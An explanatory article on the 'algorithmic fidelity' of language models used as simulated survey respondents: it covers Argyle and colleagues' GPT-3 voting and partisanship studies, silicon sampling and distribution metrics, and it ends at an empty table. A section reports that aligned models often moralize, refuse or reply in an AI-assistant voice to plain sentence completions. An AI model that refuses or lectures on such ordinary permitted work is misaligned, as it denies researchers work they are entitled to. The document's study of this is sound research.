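# Algorithmic fidelity of language models: what it means, how it is measured, and how alignment tuning can weaken it in social science research

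## How language models are trained and how they are made to answer surveys

Algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which a language model reproduces the attitudes of human subpopulations and the links between those attitudes and people's backgrounds. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) coined the term in *Out of One, Many* while testing whether GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could stand in for American survey respondents. When a prompt describes a Republican, a model with high fidelity gives Republican answers about as often as real Republicans do. Hundreds of projects have since relied on this idea, according to Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*. But GPT-3 had almost no training in how to behave. Developers have trained most of its successors to act as polite and useful assistants, which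 may make them poor substitutes for people who are biased, hostile or divided.

### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" has a high probability after "Can you come" and "bananas" has a low one. If "eat" replaces "come", "bananas" becomes more likely than "home". In symbols, the model is a conditional distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are the tokens so far and xₙ is the next one. To produce a longer text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result.

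Because each token is sampled at random, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. This is useful for simulating a survey. If a model assigns 80 percent probability to "yes" and 20 percent to "no", a thousand runs will give roughly 800 yeses and 200 noes, and a researcher can treat that split as an estimate of how a group of people would answer.

A setting called temperature changes the model's probabilities before an answer is drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.7, which Argyle and colleagues used when GPT-3 had to generate text, an 80/20 split becomes about 88/12. At T = 2, it becomes about 67/33. Near zero, even a 51/49 split gives the more likely answer almost every time. When Argyle and colleagues ran one simulation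 at 0.001, GPT-3 identified every respondent as white. A low temperature can therefore remove disagreement present in the model's probabilities, however the model was trained. Researchers cannot always control the temperature. Barolo notes that GPT-5 no longer accepts a temperature setting and offers a choice of reasoning effort instead.

### From base model to assistant

The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pretraining, developers give the model enormous quantities of human writing and adjust its numerical parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. Most of the writing comes from the web. Dolma, a public training set that Barolo describes, contains three trillion tokens, about 85 percent of them from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

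A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. To continue a forum argument well, it has to produce what each kind of participant would plausibly write next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, compare it to an author who must work out the psychology of many characters. Survey simulation depends on this ability. The model also learns to produce bigotry and falsehood, because the web has plenty of both and pretraining rewards matching the text, whatever its content. Lyman and colleagues describe base models as well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities follow the statistics of their training data. This does not mean that they match a population, because the people who write online are not a representative sample of any population.

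Base models are also awkward to use because, given a set of instructions, they are likely to write more instructions instead of following them. Developers therefore put them through alignment tuning, which covers all later training meant to make a model follow instructions and be helpful, honest and harmless. The result is called an aligned model.

The first stage is instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to predict the response token by token, much as in pretraining. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators, and Barolo reports that newer systems often use millions, some of them machine-written. Refusal training usually happens at this stage too. Developers add unsafe or offensive requests to the examples and pair them with replies that decline. Lyman and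 colleagues warn that this can have the unintended effect of leading a model to reject instructions or lecture users on whether a topic is acceptable.

In preference tuning, the model generates several answers to one prompt, and human or AI judges mark the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers by how strongly the judges would prefer them. The language model then generates new answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

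After pretraining, a model's probability for a piece of text estimates how often people would write it. Preference tuning by either method makes that probability also depend on how much the judges liked the text. These judges are rarely a cross-section of the public, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow pool of labelers among the limitations of RLHF.

Many recent models go through one more stage, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, places last in the current sequence. This stage uses reinforcement learning in which a program checks the outcome, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct. It does not reward survey answers for resembling a person's, but it changes the parameters that produce them.

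Marks and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users see. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a base model responds to a survey prompt by continuing in someone's voice, while an aligned model gives the Assistant's impression of that person.

### The same sentence before and after alignment tuning

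Lyman and colleagues gave short unfinished texts to six open models, each in a base and an aligned version. A typical text introduces a Republican who dislikes Democrats and ends with "When asked my opinion on Democrats I reply:". A base model continues the text, and a good continuation is a brief first-person opinion, such as "I dislike them".

An aligned model treats the same words as a message from a user and often replies as the Assistant. One reply thanked the speaker for being honest and continued, "As a respectful and inclusive AI, I'm happy to help you". Another read, "I cannot provide a response that promotes discriminatory or racist beliefs." Even friendly opinions could prompt a lecture. One model congratulated the speaker on appreciating people of Asian descent, then warned against reducing a whole group to a single statement.

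GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, classified the completions. With the same prompt, about 1 percent of completions from base models contained moralizing, compared with roughly 40 percent from aligned models. Under 1 percent of base completions and two thirds of aligned ones contained language in the voice of an AI assistant. Base models refused 2 percent of the time, and aligned models up to ten times as often. Lyman and colleagues then told the aligned models to complete the sentence "without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant". This reduced the share of replies with assistant language to almost a quarter, but refusals were more common when the prompt contained instructions.

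These rates come from deliberately minimal prompts about sensitive groups. The same models almost never refused on a different task that described each person more fully, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a well-designed simulation fails. They do show how much alignment tuning can change the response to the same prompt.

### From backstory to recorded answer

To simulate how individuals voted in the 2016 US presidential election, Argyle and colleagues started from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They turned each respondent's answers on ten points, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance, into short first-person statements, leaving out any question the respondent had skipped. Together, these statements form a backstory, which specifies the person the model should simulate. One backstory from a related experiment began, "Ideologically,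 I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." Silicon sampling, as they named the method, uses one backstory for each member of a real sample, so the simulated group has the same mix of people as the survey.

The question follows as another unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for". Argyle and colleagues read GPT-3's probabilities for the next token directly instead of having it generate text. "Trump", "Donald" and "TRUMP" are separate tokens, so they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that referred to the same candidate, ignored the other tokens, and rescaled the candidates' totals to sum to 1. In an invented example, the Trump tokens sum to 0.55 and the Clinton tokens to 0.15, with the remaining 0.30 spread over irrelevant words. The probability of a Trump vote is then 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.15), or about 0.79.

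To compare this probability with the respondent's actual vote, the researchers counted any value above 0.50 as a vote for the Republican. The cut-off is convenient, but it discards disagreement, much as a low temperature does. A hundred people with this backstory would all be counted as Trump voters, although the probabilities imply that about 21 of them would not vote for him.

For questions with a longer list of options, Argyle and colleagues wrote the prompt as an interview in which the respondent had answered eleven questions and left the twelfth blank. GPT-3 then generated up to five tokens to answer it. Software converted the output to lower case, removed stray spaces and looked for an exact match among the permitted answers. It gave each match the survey's numerical code and counted anything else as missing. This left 0.5 percent of the answers on party identification missing, and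 22.6 percent of those on ideology.

Reading the first token is riskier with aligned models because a reply may open with a phrase like "My answer is" before giving the answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of obtaining answers from ten open, aligned models, using 32 million simulated answers to political questions from the United States and Germany. Some methods read token probabilities. Others forced the model to choose among the permitted options, let it answer freely and then classified the text, or asked it to state a probability for every option.

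Two studies of the same model can reach different conclusions simply because they recorded its answers differently. On two German election surveys, accuracy differed by more than 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, even among set-ups that beat a random baseline, though these also differed in model size and in how the answer options were presented. Forced choice was generally best at predicting individuals' answers, while stated probabilities most closely matched how answers split within subgroups, which is nearer to what algorithmic fidelity requires.

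### Why researchers want simulated respondents

The most obvious advantage of simulated respondents is their low cost. Argyle and colleagues simulated voters in three presidential elections with 15,626 queries for $75, or about half a cent per person. Their interview experiment needed much longer prompts and cost $1,428. At these prices, a team can test several wordings of a question, drop weak measures and plan its analysis before paying any human respondents. Argyle and colleagues mainly propose using models for this kind of piloting, provided researchers have already shown that the model is faithful on the topic.

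They also see a role for simulation where no human data exist, and Lyman and colleagues hope it could offset some of the difficulties of recruiting and sampling people. This would seem to help most with groups that are hard to reach, but models may also simulate those groups worst, since people who write little online contribute little to pretraining. Barolo cautions that current models are less reliable for studying marginalized communities.

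All these uses require a model to express prejudice as often as real people do, but developers try to suppress prejudice in assistants because users did not ask for it and a widely used model could spread it at great scale. If 20 percent of a group would express dislike of some minority in a survey, a faithful simulation expresses it in about 20 percent of its answers. A model that always or never does so misrepresents the group. Lyman and colleagues point out that, for a social scientist, a helpful model accurately reflects biased and misinformed thinking. They expected the other two aims of alignment tuning, honesty and harmlessness, to interfere as well. Training for honesty might favor facts where real respondents would rely on stereotypes, and training for harmlessness might discourage any opinion about a group, especially a negative one.

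## 2022: the idea is defined and tested on GPT-3

Argyle and colleagues, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, released *Out of One, Many* as a preprint in September 2022. The journal *Political Analysis* published it in February 2023, with small changes to some of the numbers. The paper defines algorithmic fidelity, describes how to build a simulated sample and reports three tests of GPT-3. Researchers still treat it as the starting point for this kind of work. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), which uses language models to reconstruct voting from people's social backgrounds, calls the framework foundational.

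### Many biases instead of one

In 2022, Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 has many biases, each tied to a particular kind of person, and that the prompt determines which of them appears in the output. Most discussion at the time treated bias as a single property of the whole system, and developers tried to reduce how racist or sexist a model was. Argyle and colleagues thought this was too coarse because training text comes from people who disagree with one another, so a model that predicts it well should reproduce opposing prejudices.

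GPT-3 described the parties differently depending on the backstory it was given. One backstory described a young, upper-class white man who was conservative and a strong Republican. GPT-3 continued it with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist" when asked for four words that describe Democrats. Another backstory described an extremely liberal Hispanic man who was a strong Democrat, and GPT-3 described Republicans as "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic". A single score for partisan bias would average these two hostile lists and might come out near zero.

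A model's output when prompted without a backstory is therefore a poor guide to how well it can simulate any particular group. Argyle and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data differs from the trends in its subgroups. GPT-3's default answer to a political question blends the answers of many kinds of writers and may not resemble any of them.

"Out of One, Many" claims that when GPT-3 is given a suitable backstory, the spread of its answers should resemble the spread of answers in the matching part of the population. The paper does not claim that GPT-3 could simulate a specific person, or that all its answers would make sense.

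### What the definition requires

Argyle and colleagues define algorithmic fidelity as how closely a model reproduces the "complex patterns of relationships" between ideas, attitudes and social context in a range of human subpopulations. Earlier in the article, they describe it more simply as how accurately a model reflects the response distributions of different groups. The simpler version is easier to test because it only requires comparing how often real and simulated members of a group give each answer to a question.

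A model can satisfy the narrow reading but fail the full definition. Suppose half the members of a group want lower taxes, and those same members are the ones who want less immigration. A model might answer "yes" to each question half of the time, but independently. It would match the group's attitudes on each question, but only a quarter of its simulated respondents would hold both views, compared with half of the real group. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the two attitudes are unrelated.

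A model can also fail in the opposite way, with realistic links between answers but unrealistic shares of people giving each answer. Later work names the two properties separately. *Beyond the Mean*, which tests ways of improving simulated surveys with a small human sample, calls similarity between distributions "marginal fidelity" and treats structural fidelity as a separate axis.

Argyle and colleagues asked for more than matching shares because they wanted to use GPT-3 on questions that no survey had yet asked, which have no human answers to match. A good match on old questions supports this use only if it comes from associations between concepts that resemble those of people. They argue that GPT-3 has such associations, but they observed only its outputs in their three studies, so they inferred similar underlying associations from similar answers.

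### Four criteria

To judge whether a model is faithful enough for research, Argyle and colleagues set four criteria as a minimum.

The Social Science Turing Test requires that people cannot distinguish the model's text from text that humans wrote for the same task. If the model writes the list "Liberal, Socialist, Communist, Atheist", a judge should be no more likely to attribute it to a computer than a list written by a real respondent.

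Backward continuity means that a reader can infer the backstory from the answer. The same judge, who knows nothing about the author of the list, should be able to guess that a Republican wrote it.

Forward continuity means that the answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. For example, a model should complete "In 2016, I voted for" with a candidate's name, and answer "yes" or "no" when an interviewer asks for one of the two. An aligned model that responds to an unfinished sentence with a lecture fails this criterion, even if it has accurate information about the group.

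Pattern correspondence is the criterion closest to the definition of algorithmic fidelity. It requires simulated data to show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as human data. In the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), for instance, church attendance is clearly linked to political ideology but barely to gender. A faithful simulation should reproduce the link to ideology without adding one to gender.

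Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any criterion, because the right statistic depends on the data and on the standards of each discipline. They instead ask for repeated support across several data sources, measures and groups. This is reasonable for a new idea, but two researchers can accept the same criteria and data and still disagree on whether a model has passed. Later users have also interpreted the criteria differently. Lyman and colleagues, for example, took pattern correspondence to mean that responses cover the full range of variation expected among people, which is a different requirement from reproducing relationships.

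### How silicon sampling corrects the mix of people

GPT-3's training text contains groups in the wrong proportions, which would be a problem even if GPT-3 simulated every group perfectly. Silicon sampling is meant to correct this.

Let V be a person's vote and B their background. The share of people who have a given background and vote a given way is

P(V, B) = P(V | B) × P(B),

where P(V | B) is the probability of the vote among people with that background and P(B) is how common the background is. Adding up over all backgrounds gives the overall result:

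P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B).

A language model contains some version of both terms, but its P(B) reflects who writes online. Argyle and colleagues therefore keep the model's P(V | B) and take P(B) from a nationally representative survey. They do not need to calculate the sum, because averaging the results over one backstory per survey respondent already applies the right weights.

In an invented example, one group votes 90 percent Republican and another votes 10 percent Republican. If the first group wrote 30 percent of the training text and the second wrote 70 percent, the model's overall Republican share would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the groups are equally large in the electorate, the correct share is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. Silicon sampling moves the estimate from 34 to 50 percent without changing the model. Pollsters use the same principle when they weight an unbalanced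 sample.

The correction works only if P(V | B) is accurate, as Argyle and colleagues acknowledge. If the model estimated 80 percent for the first group instead of 90, the corrected estimate would be 45 percent, and reweighting the groups would not fix the error. Errors can also cancel, so a model that estimated 80 and 20 percent for the two groups would be wrong about both and still give 50 percent overall. A correct total is therefore weak evidence of fidelity, and the results for subgroups matter more.

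Another limit is that silicon sampling corrects the mix of only those traits stated in the backstories. Other traits stay in the proportions found in the training text. The backstories for the voting study did not mention education, for example. If Republicans with degrees write more online than other Republicans, GPT-3's simulated Republicans may lean toward graduates' opinions, even when the sample contains the right number of Republicans.

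### Describing Democrats and Republicans in four words

The first study used an existing survey, "Pigeonholing Partisans", which had asked Americans to write four words describing Republicans and four describing Democrats. *Supplementary Materials*, the appendix to the journal article, describes how Argyle, Busby and colleagues built a matching sample with GPT-3. They selected the 2,107 respondents who had reported their party, ethnicity, gender, income and age, and wrote a backstory for each. GPT-3 then produced two lists per backstory, and software extracted the first four words or phrases from each list. Removing unusable answers left 7,675 lists, 3,592 by people and 4,083 by GPT-3, which had followed the instructions more often than the people had.

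They hired 2,873 people through an online survey platform to judge the lists. Each judge first read eight lists, guessed each author's party, and rated each list's tone, extremity and content, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. The judges then learned that a computer had written some of the lists, and guessed whether a person or a computer had written each of eight more.

The judges could not tell the human lists from GPT-3's, even though GPT-3's were longer, averaging 7.8 words against 4.5. They attributed 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's to humans, a gap well within chance. The result supports the first criterion, but the test is easy to pass. Four words contain very little information about who wrote them, less than a paragraph of opinion would, and the judges mistook almost 40 percent of the human lists for a computer's work.

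The content was similar too. Human lists mentioned personality traits in 72.6 percent of cases and GPT-3's in 66.8 percent, while judges called 38.6 percent of the human lists and 39.9 percent of GPT-3's extreme. GPT-3 mentioned social groups about 8 percentage points more often than people did. The overall difference in tone was only about 1 point, but some groups differed more. When the subject was Democrats, judges rated the lists from GPT-3's simulated liberals as positive about 10 points less often than those from real liberals, and the lists from its simulated moderates about 9 points more often than those from real moderates.

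Backward continuity is measured here by how often judges identified the party of a list's author. Argyle and colleagues report that judges did so 59.5 percent of the time for human lists and 52.2 percent for GPT-3's (60.1 and 52.8 percent in the preprint). Guessing among Republican, Democrat and independent would give 33 percent. GPT-3's lists therefore carried clear signs of the backstory, but weaker ones than the human lists.

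Argyle and colleagues calculated these percentages for a favorable case, lists by a white Democratic woman of average age and income. The percentages are predictions from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each characteristic separately. In the same regression, judges were 28.5 percentage points less likely to identify an independent correctly. That implies a success rate of about 31 percent for human lists by independents and 24 percent for GPT-3's, neither better than guessing. The failure is partly the judges', because even the lists independents wrote themselves gave few clues. Still, the result means the evidence for backward continuity comes mainly from people who identify with a party.

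### Predicting votes in three elections

The second study covered the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. For each ANES respondent, the researchers compared the reported vote with the vote GPT-3 predicted, using a probability cut-off of 0.50.

They used several measures. Agreement is the share of respondents whose simulated and reported votes match. Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for matches expected by chance. It equals (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The tetrachoric correlation, which Argyle and colleagues emphasize, assumes that each yes-or-no variable reflects an underlying continuous tendency, and estimates the correlation between the two tendencies.

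| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share among respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3's average Republican probability | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Agreement, all respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa, all respondents | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Tetrachoric correlation, all respondents | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Agreement, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |
| Tetrachoric correlation, pure independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

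The correlations are high for men and women, across age groups, and for both churchgoers and non-churchgoers. They also rise slightly over time, while the error in the overall vote share grows from about 1 point in 2012 to 6 points in 2020. A 6-point error in one candidate's share of a two-party vote is a 12-point error in the margin, which would be a serious failure for a pollster. Argyle and colleagues consider the differences relatively small, and note that a model can lean toward one candidate overall and still order people correctly. That is true, but it also means that a high correlation does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the overall vote share.

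GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 and so contained no reports of the 2020 election, yet the model predicted individual votes better for 2020 than for the earlier years. Argyle and colleagues take this as a sign that, with the right prompt, GPT-3 can represent people outside the period of its training text. But the prompt stated that Trump was the Republican candidate and Biden the Democratic one, so when a respondent's backstory included a party, GPT-3 only had to connect the party with the name. The result shows that an association between party and vote carries over to a new election. This is useful, but it does not require any knowledge of how voters reacted to the events of 2020.

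Pure independents, who lean toward neither party, are a harder test because their backstories contain no such cue. GPT-3 still had their race, age, gender, ideology, church attendance and other details, except where a respondent had skipped a question. Even so, its predictions for 2020 matched their votes only 53 percent of the time, little better than guessing between two options, and the correlation was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters difficult to predict, because they are the least interested in politics and the most torn between the parties. This is a fair defense of GPT-3, since nobody can predict votes that backgrounds do not determine, but the result is still not evidence of fidelity. Agreement for strong partisans was 97 percent in all three years, but a rule based on party alone would also do very well for them.

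Agreement can also be high when a simulation captures little of the differences within a group. Among liberals in 2016, agreement was 95 percent but kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 93 percent agreement, because nearly all liberals voted for Clinton and GPT-3 predicted that nearly all would. Discussing a similar pattern among strong Democrats, Argyle and colleagues attribute the low values to a flaw in the statistics, which become unreliable when a group hardly varies. A few unusual voters can indeed change kappa a good deal. But GPT-3 did not identify those voters well, and they are the ones for whom the backstory's other details had to matter.

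The cut-off at 0.50 makes this harder to assess. Suppose that people with a certain backstory vote Republican 79 percent of the time. A simulation that drew votes at this rate would reproduce the group's vote split, but it would match individual respondents only 67 percent of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). Counting everyone as a Republican would match 79 percent. A simulation can therefore agree with more individuals by removing the minority that algorithmic fidelity requires it to keep. The researchers repeated one of their agreement measures with the original probabilities and found no meaningful change. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* avoids the problem by keeping the full probabilities over all parties.

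### Which parts of the backstory mattered

Argyle and colleagues used the 2016 data to test whether the other nine elements of the backstory added much beyond party membership. They ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They removed elements one at a time, removed party and ideology together, and tried backstories with only one element.

Party was the most informative element of the backstory, ahead of ideology, but no single element accounted for all of GPT-3's accuracy. With party and ideology removed, the remaining eight elements together still predicted votes better than any single element. Some elements, including the respondent's state and interest in politics, slightly reduced accuracy. Without a backstory, GPT-3 assigned every simulated person the same vote, which is equivalent to guessing.

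So GPT-3 was combining several pieces of information, which is better evidence for fidelity than the headline correlations. The poor results for independents suggest that the combination adds less when party is missing. But independents are also an unusual group, and removing party from a Republican's backstory is a different test from simulating someone who has no party. Argyle and colleagues used their first template without trying to improve it, so better wording might have raised the accuracy.

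They also ran the voting task on other language models from five families, including GPT-2 and Jurassic, a commercial competitor of GPT-3. The largest models did very well, but an open model with 6 billion parameters came close to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This may be because the social knowledge needed to simulate voters is common in web text, so even a modest model acquires it. Or the task may be too easy to separate good simulators from mediocre ones once the backstory includes party and ideology. The comparison alone does not show which explanation is right.

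### Reproducing the links between survey answers

The third study is the most direct test of the full definition. Argyle and colleagues took twelve questions from the 2016 ANES, covering demographics, attitudes and political behavior. GPT-3 answered each question using the interview prompt, which contained the respondent's real answers to the other eleven. The researchers later merged the questions on whether a person had voted and for whom, which left eleven variables.

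To measure how strongly two variables go together, they used Cramer's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1))).

Here n is the number of respondents, and k is the number of possible answers to whichever question has fewer. The statistic χ² measures how far the observed combinations of answers differ from those expected if the two questions were unrelated. V ranges from 0, for no association, to 1, for the strongest possible. In the earlier example of two equal groups that vote Republican at 90 and 10 percent, V for group and vote is 0.8.

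Argyle and colleagues calculated V for each pair of variables in the human data, then again after replacing the human answers for one variable with GPT-3's. They report an average difference of 0.026 and describe the match as stunning. The preprint gave the difference as −0.026. The tables in the supplement subtract GPT-3's value from the human one, so the positive sign means that links between variables were slightly weaker in the simulated data.

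In an average of this kind, errors in opposite directions cancel, and many did here. The individual differences range from −0.17 to 0.24. The average absolute difference in the supplement's tables is about 0.054, roughly a third of the average association among the human respondents, which is about 0.16.

Even this may overstate GPT-3's accuracy, because V tends to exceed zero by chance when a variable has many possible values, as age does. If age was entered in single years, as seems likely, then with about 1,800 respondents, V between age and any other variable would be near 0.20 even if the two were unrelated. The reported values for age are all close to 0.20 in both sources, including the one between age and gender, so these pairs agree almost automatically. Without them, the average error rises to about 0.063 and the average V in the human data falls to about 0.15.

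The simulated data preserved the strongest political relationships. Party and vote had the largest V in both datasets, at 0.47 among the human respondents and 0.37 in GPT-3's data. For party and ideology, V was 0.37 among the respondents and 0.32 in the simulation. The simulation was less accurate on religion. The association between ideology and church attendance fell from 0.28 among the respondents to 0.07 when GPT-3 supplied the answer on church attendance. GPT-3 also created a link between discussing politics and going to church, with a V of 0.18 compared with 0.01 in the human data. A researcher who used the simulated data to choose hypotheses about religion would have pursued this link instead of the one between ideology and church attendance.

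V also does not show the direction of an association. If GPT-3's simulated churchgoers had been as liberal as real churchgoers are conservative, V would still have matched. A match in V alone therefore cannot rule out such reversals, though the voting study makes them unlikely for party and ideology.

The supplement's descriptive statistics show that the overall shares of simulated answers were often far from the human ones. About 80 percent of the respondents in the analysis were white, but GPT-3 answered "white" for nearly all of them. It answered "male" for about 80 percent, although only half were male, and the ages it gave averaged 35.5 instead of 50.1. It gave almost none of them a graduate degree. When the interview offered "someone else" alongside Clinton and Trump, about half of GPT-3's simulated voters chose it, compared with about a tenth of the real ones. The voting study could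 not reveal this tendency because it counted only tokens that referred to one of the two main candidates.

These errors are striking because GPT-3 was given the respondent's real answers to the other questions. Here the model failed to match shares, which is the narrow reading of fidelity, but did moderately well on relationships. Silicon sampling cannot correct these errors because the mix of backstories was already right and the error was in P(V | B) itself, where V is now race or gender.

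Argyle and colleagues ran some checks on the method. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the average difference in V only from 0.026 to 0.029. Using simulated answers for both variables in a pair added noise but left a similar overall pattern. GPT-3 usually gave one of the permitted answers. According to the supplement, its answers were missing in 3.6 percent of cases for party identification and 4.2 percent for ideology, compared with 22.7 percent for human respondents on ideology. The comparison included only the 1,781 people, out of 4,270, for whom both the human and GPT-3 answers were valid on every question. Respondents who skip questions about politics probably differ from those who answer them all, so the results may not extend to people less engaged in politics.

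### Beyond GPT-3 and American politics

All three studies concern politics in the United States, which was a favorable place to start because two parties dominate, party membership predicts a wide range of attitudes, and Americans write a great deal about politics online. Argyle and colleagues chose the subject partly because decades of research had established which relationships to expect. They limited their conclusions to US politics and invited others to test GPT-3's fidelity in other domains. Researchers have since tried the approach on European elections, where the model has to predict a choice among several parties instead of two main candidates.

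Argyle and colleagues were confident in GPT-3 as a tool for piloting studies of American politics. The four-word study, which cost $29 to simulate, shows how this could work. From GPT-3's lists alone, a researcher would have learned that people describe the two parties in different terms, that they mention personality traits most often, and that their tone depends on their own politics. All three findings hold in the human data. The evidence supports broad, exploratory findings like these better than it supports estimates of how many people hold a view. Argyle and colleagues also warned that a model able to imitate specific groups could help someone target those groups with misinformation or fraud.

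Three years later, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* about what one successful test can establish. They describe their original study as an attempt to reproduce average values and the relationships between demographics and attitudes. Other teams had tested whether models matched the attitudes of particular subgroups, or whether simulated answers varied as much as real ones, and had reached less favorable conclusions. They write that success on one of these measures is unlikely to imply success on the others, and that success with one model and task does not carry over to another. They recommend that researchers validate a model every time they use one.

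The researchers' code calls "davinci", the original GPT-3 without alignment tuning, and the models they compared with it also predate the spread of chat assistants. Their results therefore describe what a model can learn about American voters from predicting text. The researchers did not test whether a model's answers still reflect that knowledge after developers train it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

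## How the measures moved from correlations to whole distributions

Argyle and colleagues judged GPT-3 mainly by correlations and by how many individual votes it matched. A simulation can do well on both while misrepresenting how opinion splits within a group. Later researchers therefore compared whole response distributions, group by group, and also checked how much answers vary and how answers to different questions are related. A model can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another.

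In a hypothetical survey, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question about whether they favor a policy. In group A, 60 percent say yes, and in group B, 40 percent do. The majority model always gives the more common answer in the group it simulates, so it answers "yes" for everyone in A and "no" for everyone in B. The faithful model draws each answer at random, with a 60 percent chance of "yes" for A and 40 percent for B. The group-blind model answers "yes" half the time, regardless of group.

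### Totals and individuals

The error in the overall percentage is |q − p|, where p is the share of people who favor the policy and q is the model's share. The majority model's share is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50, which equals p because its errors on the two groups cancel. The other two models also have an error of zero.

For questions with K answer options, researchers often average the errors over the options: (1/K) × Σ |qₖ − pₖ|. Leaving out an uncommon answer adds little to this average, so a simulated panel can omit many such answers and still have a low average error. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026), a study from the company Minds AI Labs, used questions on which respondents could tick several options. Counting each option once per model, 66 of 128 options were never chosen in simulated panels of up to 500 people.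 With two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1 percent of real respondents.

The majority model matches individuals' answers 60 percent of the time in each group, but the faithful model matches them only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. Leaving out a group's minority raises agreement, as with the 0.50 cut-off in the GPT-3 voting study. When a person's group is the only information available, no strategy produces higher agreement than the majority model's.

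Some people's votes are also impossible to predict from a backstory. Ahnert and colleagues identified the 2016 voters who were hardest for a statistical model to classify. One was a strong Democrat from California who voted for Trump, and another was an extremely conservative, strong Republican from Texas who voted for Clinton. A faithful sample must include a few voters like these, but the language model does not have to predict which individuals they are.

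### Distances between distributions

Total variation distance, ½ × Σ |qₖ − pₖ|, is the share of answers that would have to change for two response distributions to match. The majority model scores ½ × (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.40 for group A and also 0.40 for group B. If a researcher pools the groups before comparing, the distance is zero. The group-blind model, which does not distinguish between the groups, scores 0.10 for each and so looks much better than the majority model.

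Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a group answers "agree" on a five-point scale. One model answers "strongly agree" for all of them and another "strongly disagree". Both have a total variation distance of 1, although the first is only one step away. Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, also counts how far the answers have to move:

W = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ |Qₖ − Pₖ|,

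where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of people and of simulated respondents who chose option k or any option before it, and the sum runs from 1 to K − 1. The first model scores 0.25 and the second 0.75. With only two options, the two distances are equal, so the majority model again scores 0.40. Wasserstein distance treats every step on the scale as the same size, which is a simplification, since the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be smaller than the one from "neutral" to "agree".

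### Spread and association

To measure variance collapse, researchers divide the variance of the simulated answers by that of the human answers. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share who answer yes. Within each group, the variance is 0.24 for the real members and 0 for the majority model, so the ratio is 0. Pooling the groups hides the problem again, because the combined variance is 0.25 for both the people and the model.

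Entropy, −Σ pₖ × log₂ pₖ, is another measure of spread, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common. In the example, it is 0.97 bits within each real group and 0 in the majority model. On longer scales, entropy can rise while variance falls. If half of a group chooses 1 and the other half 5, the variance is 4 and the entropy 1 bit. If the group spreads evenly over all five options, the variance falls to 2 and the entropy rises to 2.3 bits. A model that replaced moderate answers with extreme ones could therefore raise the variance while removing most of the variety. Neither measure shows which answer is more popular, so a model that reversed a 90/10 split would still match the real group's variance and entropy exactly.

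Another check is how strongly a person's group predicts their answer. The statistic η² (eta squared) is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. For the people in the example, it is 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04, so group membership explains 4 percent of the variation in answers. For the majority model, group membership explains all of the variation. Cramér's V, which Argyle and colleagues used, is 0.2 for the people and 1 for the model.

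The full definition of fidelity also covers associations between answers to different questions. Suppose a second policy has the same 60/40 split, and views on the two policies are unrelated within each group. The correlation between the two answers (their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations) is then 0.04, but in the majority model it is 1. A researcher relying on the model would wrongly conclude that the two policies belong to a single ideology.

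| | Majority model | Group-blind model | Faithful model |
|---|---|---|---|
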